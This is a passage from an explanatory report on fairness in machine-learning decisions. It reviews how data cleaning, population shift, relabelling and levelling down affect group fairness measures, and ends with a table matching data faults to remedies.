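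Earlier studies of these prompting methods had reported better results, partly because they used test sets with equal numbers from each group and label. When Li and colleagues switched from balanced test sets to ones with the natural mix of people, the selection-rate difference rose by 138% and the equal-opportunity gap by 50%. They also fine-tuned language models on all the training records, with and without data repair. This worked better than prompting, but it didn't make the models significantly fairer than conventional ones.

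### Data cleaning

Companies routinely clean data for reasons unrelated to fairness, and this can widen gaps between groups. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, evaluated 26,400 models on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. They compared cleaned and uncleaned data on equal opportunity and on predictive parity, which requires favourable predictions to be correct equally often for each group. The table shows in how many comparisons cleaning made models significantly fairer or less fair.

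| What the cleaning changed | Comparisons per measure | Equal opportunity: fairer / less fair | Predictive parity: fairer / less fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 108 | 16 / 40 | 33 / 24 |
| Outliers | 189 | 7 / 92 | 28 / 45 |
| Suspect labels | 21 | 17 / 1 | 7 / 10 |

Cleaning made results less fair in 212 of 636 comparisons and fairer in 108. Nearly all of the difference comes from cleaning outliers. Without those comparisons, the totals are 75 and 73. Replacing outliers with an average also lowered accuracy in almost half of the comparisons.

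The alternative to filling in missing values was to delete incomplete records from the training data. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) describes an earlier study of six datasets that also found lower fairness, but higher accuracy, with filling in than with deletion. Deletion is also risky if one group has more missing values. In the Adult data, about 6% of records are missing both employer type and occupation, which *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) takes as a sign that values are not missing at random.

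Guha and colleagues used a program to flag suspicious labels in the training data and flip them, then tested the resulting models against the original labels. The results look encouraging, but nobody knew the true labels, so some of the apparent gains may come from matching incorrect labels.

Teams can often clean data without reducing fairness. In 37 of 40 combinations of dataset, group, error type and measure, at least one cleaning technique did not reduce fairness. A team can find such a technique by comparing the groups' results before and after cleaning.

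### When the population changes

A repair that works on last year's records may fail on next year's applicants. For example, the model that recommends everyone without a career break selects 96% of men and 40% of women. If only 10 of the next 50 women have had a break, it will select 80% of women. If the rate for men stays at 96%, the gap will shrink from 56 points to 16 without any change to the model, but a different group of applicants could just as easily widen it.

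The few available tests have mixed results. *FARE* (2022) trained a feature-transforming method on Californian census data from 2015, and its results were somewhat worse on data from 2016. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) removed half of the women from the training data, trained models to predict kidney injury, and tested them on patients, half of whom lacked a blood measurement. A fairness constraint still cut the measured unfairness from 0.040 to 0.019, with almost no loss of predictive performance. But that constraint acts on training, so the result is weak evidence of how well data repair works.

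*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) reweights census and COMPAS records to simulate a change in the groups' sizes. Changing only the sizes is a mild test for selection rates, because a fixed model still selects the same share of each group if the makeup of each group stays the same. Changes within groups, such as the career breaks, are harder to anticipate.

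### Equal rates and wrong labels

Critics object that repair can improve a fairness measure without improving the decisions. If, as before, the managers hired all 30 suitable men but only 10 of the 30 suitable women, the labels are wrong for 20 women. The builder switches the labels in 10 pairs, and the women chosen by the scoring model all happen to be suitable. The selection-rate difference falls to zero, but 20 labels are still wrong, now for 10 women and 10 men.

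Repair can also make a model less fair. For example, a model might recommend the 30 hired men, the 10 hired women and 10 of the suitable women whom the managers rejected. Measured against the managers' decisions, it wrongly recommends 25% of rejected women and no rejected men, so it fails equalized odds. Dropping the 10 extra women would make it pass, but would reduce the share of suitable women it recommends from two-thirds to one-third. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) warns that existing methods can increase inequality in this way when labels are less accurate for one group. The audit may not reveal the problem, since *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) points out that wrong labels in the test data make audit results unreliable too.

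Methods can also close a gap by making results worse for everyone, which is called levelling down. Studies of images and text have found this. Something similar happened when Li and colleagues flipped labels in the examples they gave GPT-4o-mini. On the reoffending task, the equal-opportunity gap between races was 78 points with no examples and 25 points with the flipped ones, but accuracy fell from 64% to 44%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

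Chen, Li and colleagues reply that methods for tabular data mostly move benefits from one group to the other. The disadvantaged group's selection rate fell in only 8 of their 256 comparisons. They also applied MirrorFair to the disadvantaged group alone. This helped that group without lowering the other's results, and the overall selection rate was only about 0.01 higher than when they applied the method to everyone. The approach might suit a lender that can approve a few more loans, but an employer filling 20 vacancies can't select more people from one group without selecting fewer from the other. It also treats people differently according to their group, which the law may forbid.

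Kamiran and Calders answer the objection about labels by pointing out that discrimination law applies to the decisions an employer makes now, so training on uncorrected prejudiced records is not a neutral choice. In the relabelling example, women bore all 20 errors before the repair and half of them afterwards. That is fairer, even if the employer is no better at finding suitable people. This argument justifies repair as a stopgap, but it doesn't show that the repaired data are correct.

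### Faults that data repair can fix

Data repair is the right remedy when the records are incomplete or wrong and the builder has a way to get better information.

| Fault | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|
| A group has few records, but sound labels | Collect more, or reweigh or resample until then |
| Features describe one group poorly | Measure them again or add better ones |
| Clerks entered some labels wrongly | Check the labels against the original documents |
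| Labels reflect prejudice | Obtain a new label, such as a work test |
| One simple model can't fit groups with different patterns | Change the model, as in the clinic example with two slopes |
| A list or a hurried user caused the skew | Change how people see and use the output, and record what they saw |

Reweighing, resampling and relabelling are the easiest methods to try because they need only the existing records. That also means they can't be used to identify which of the 40 rejected women could have done the job.
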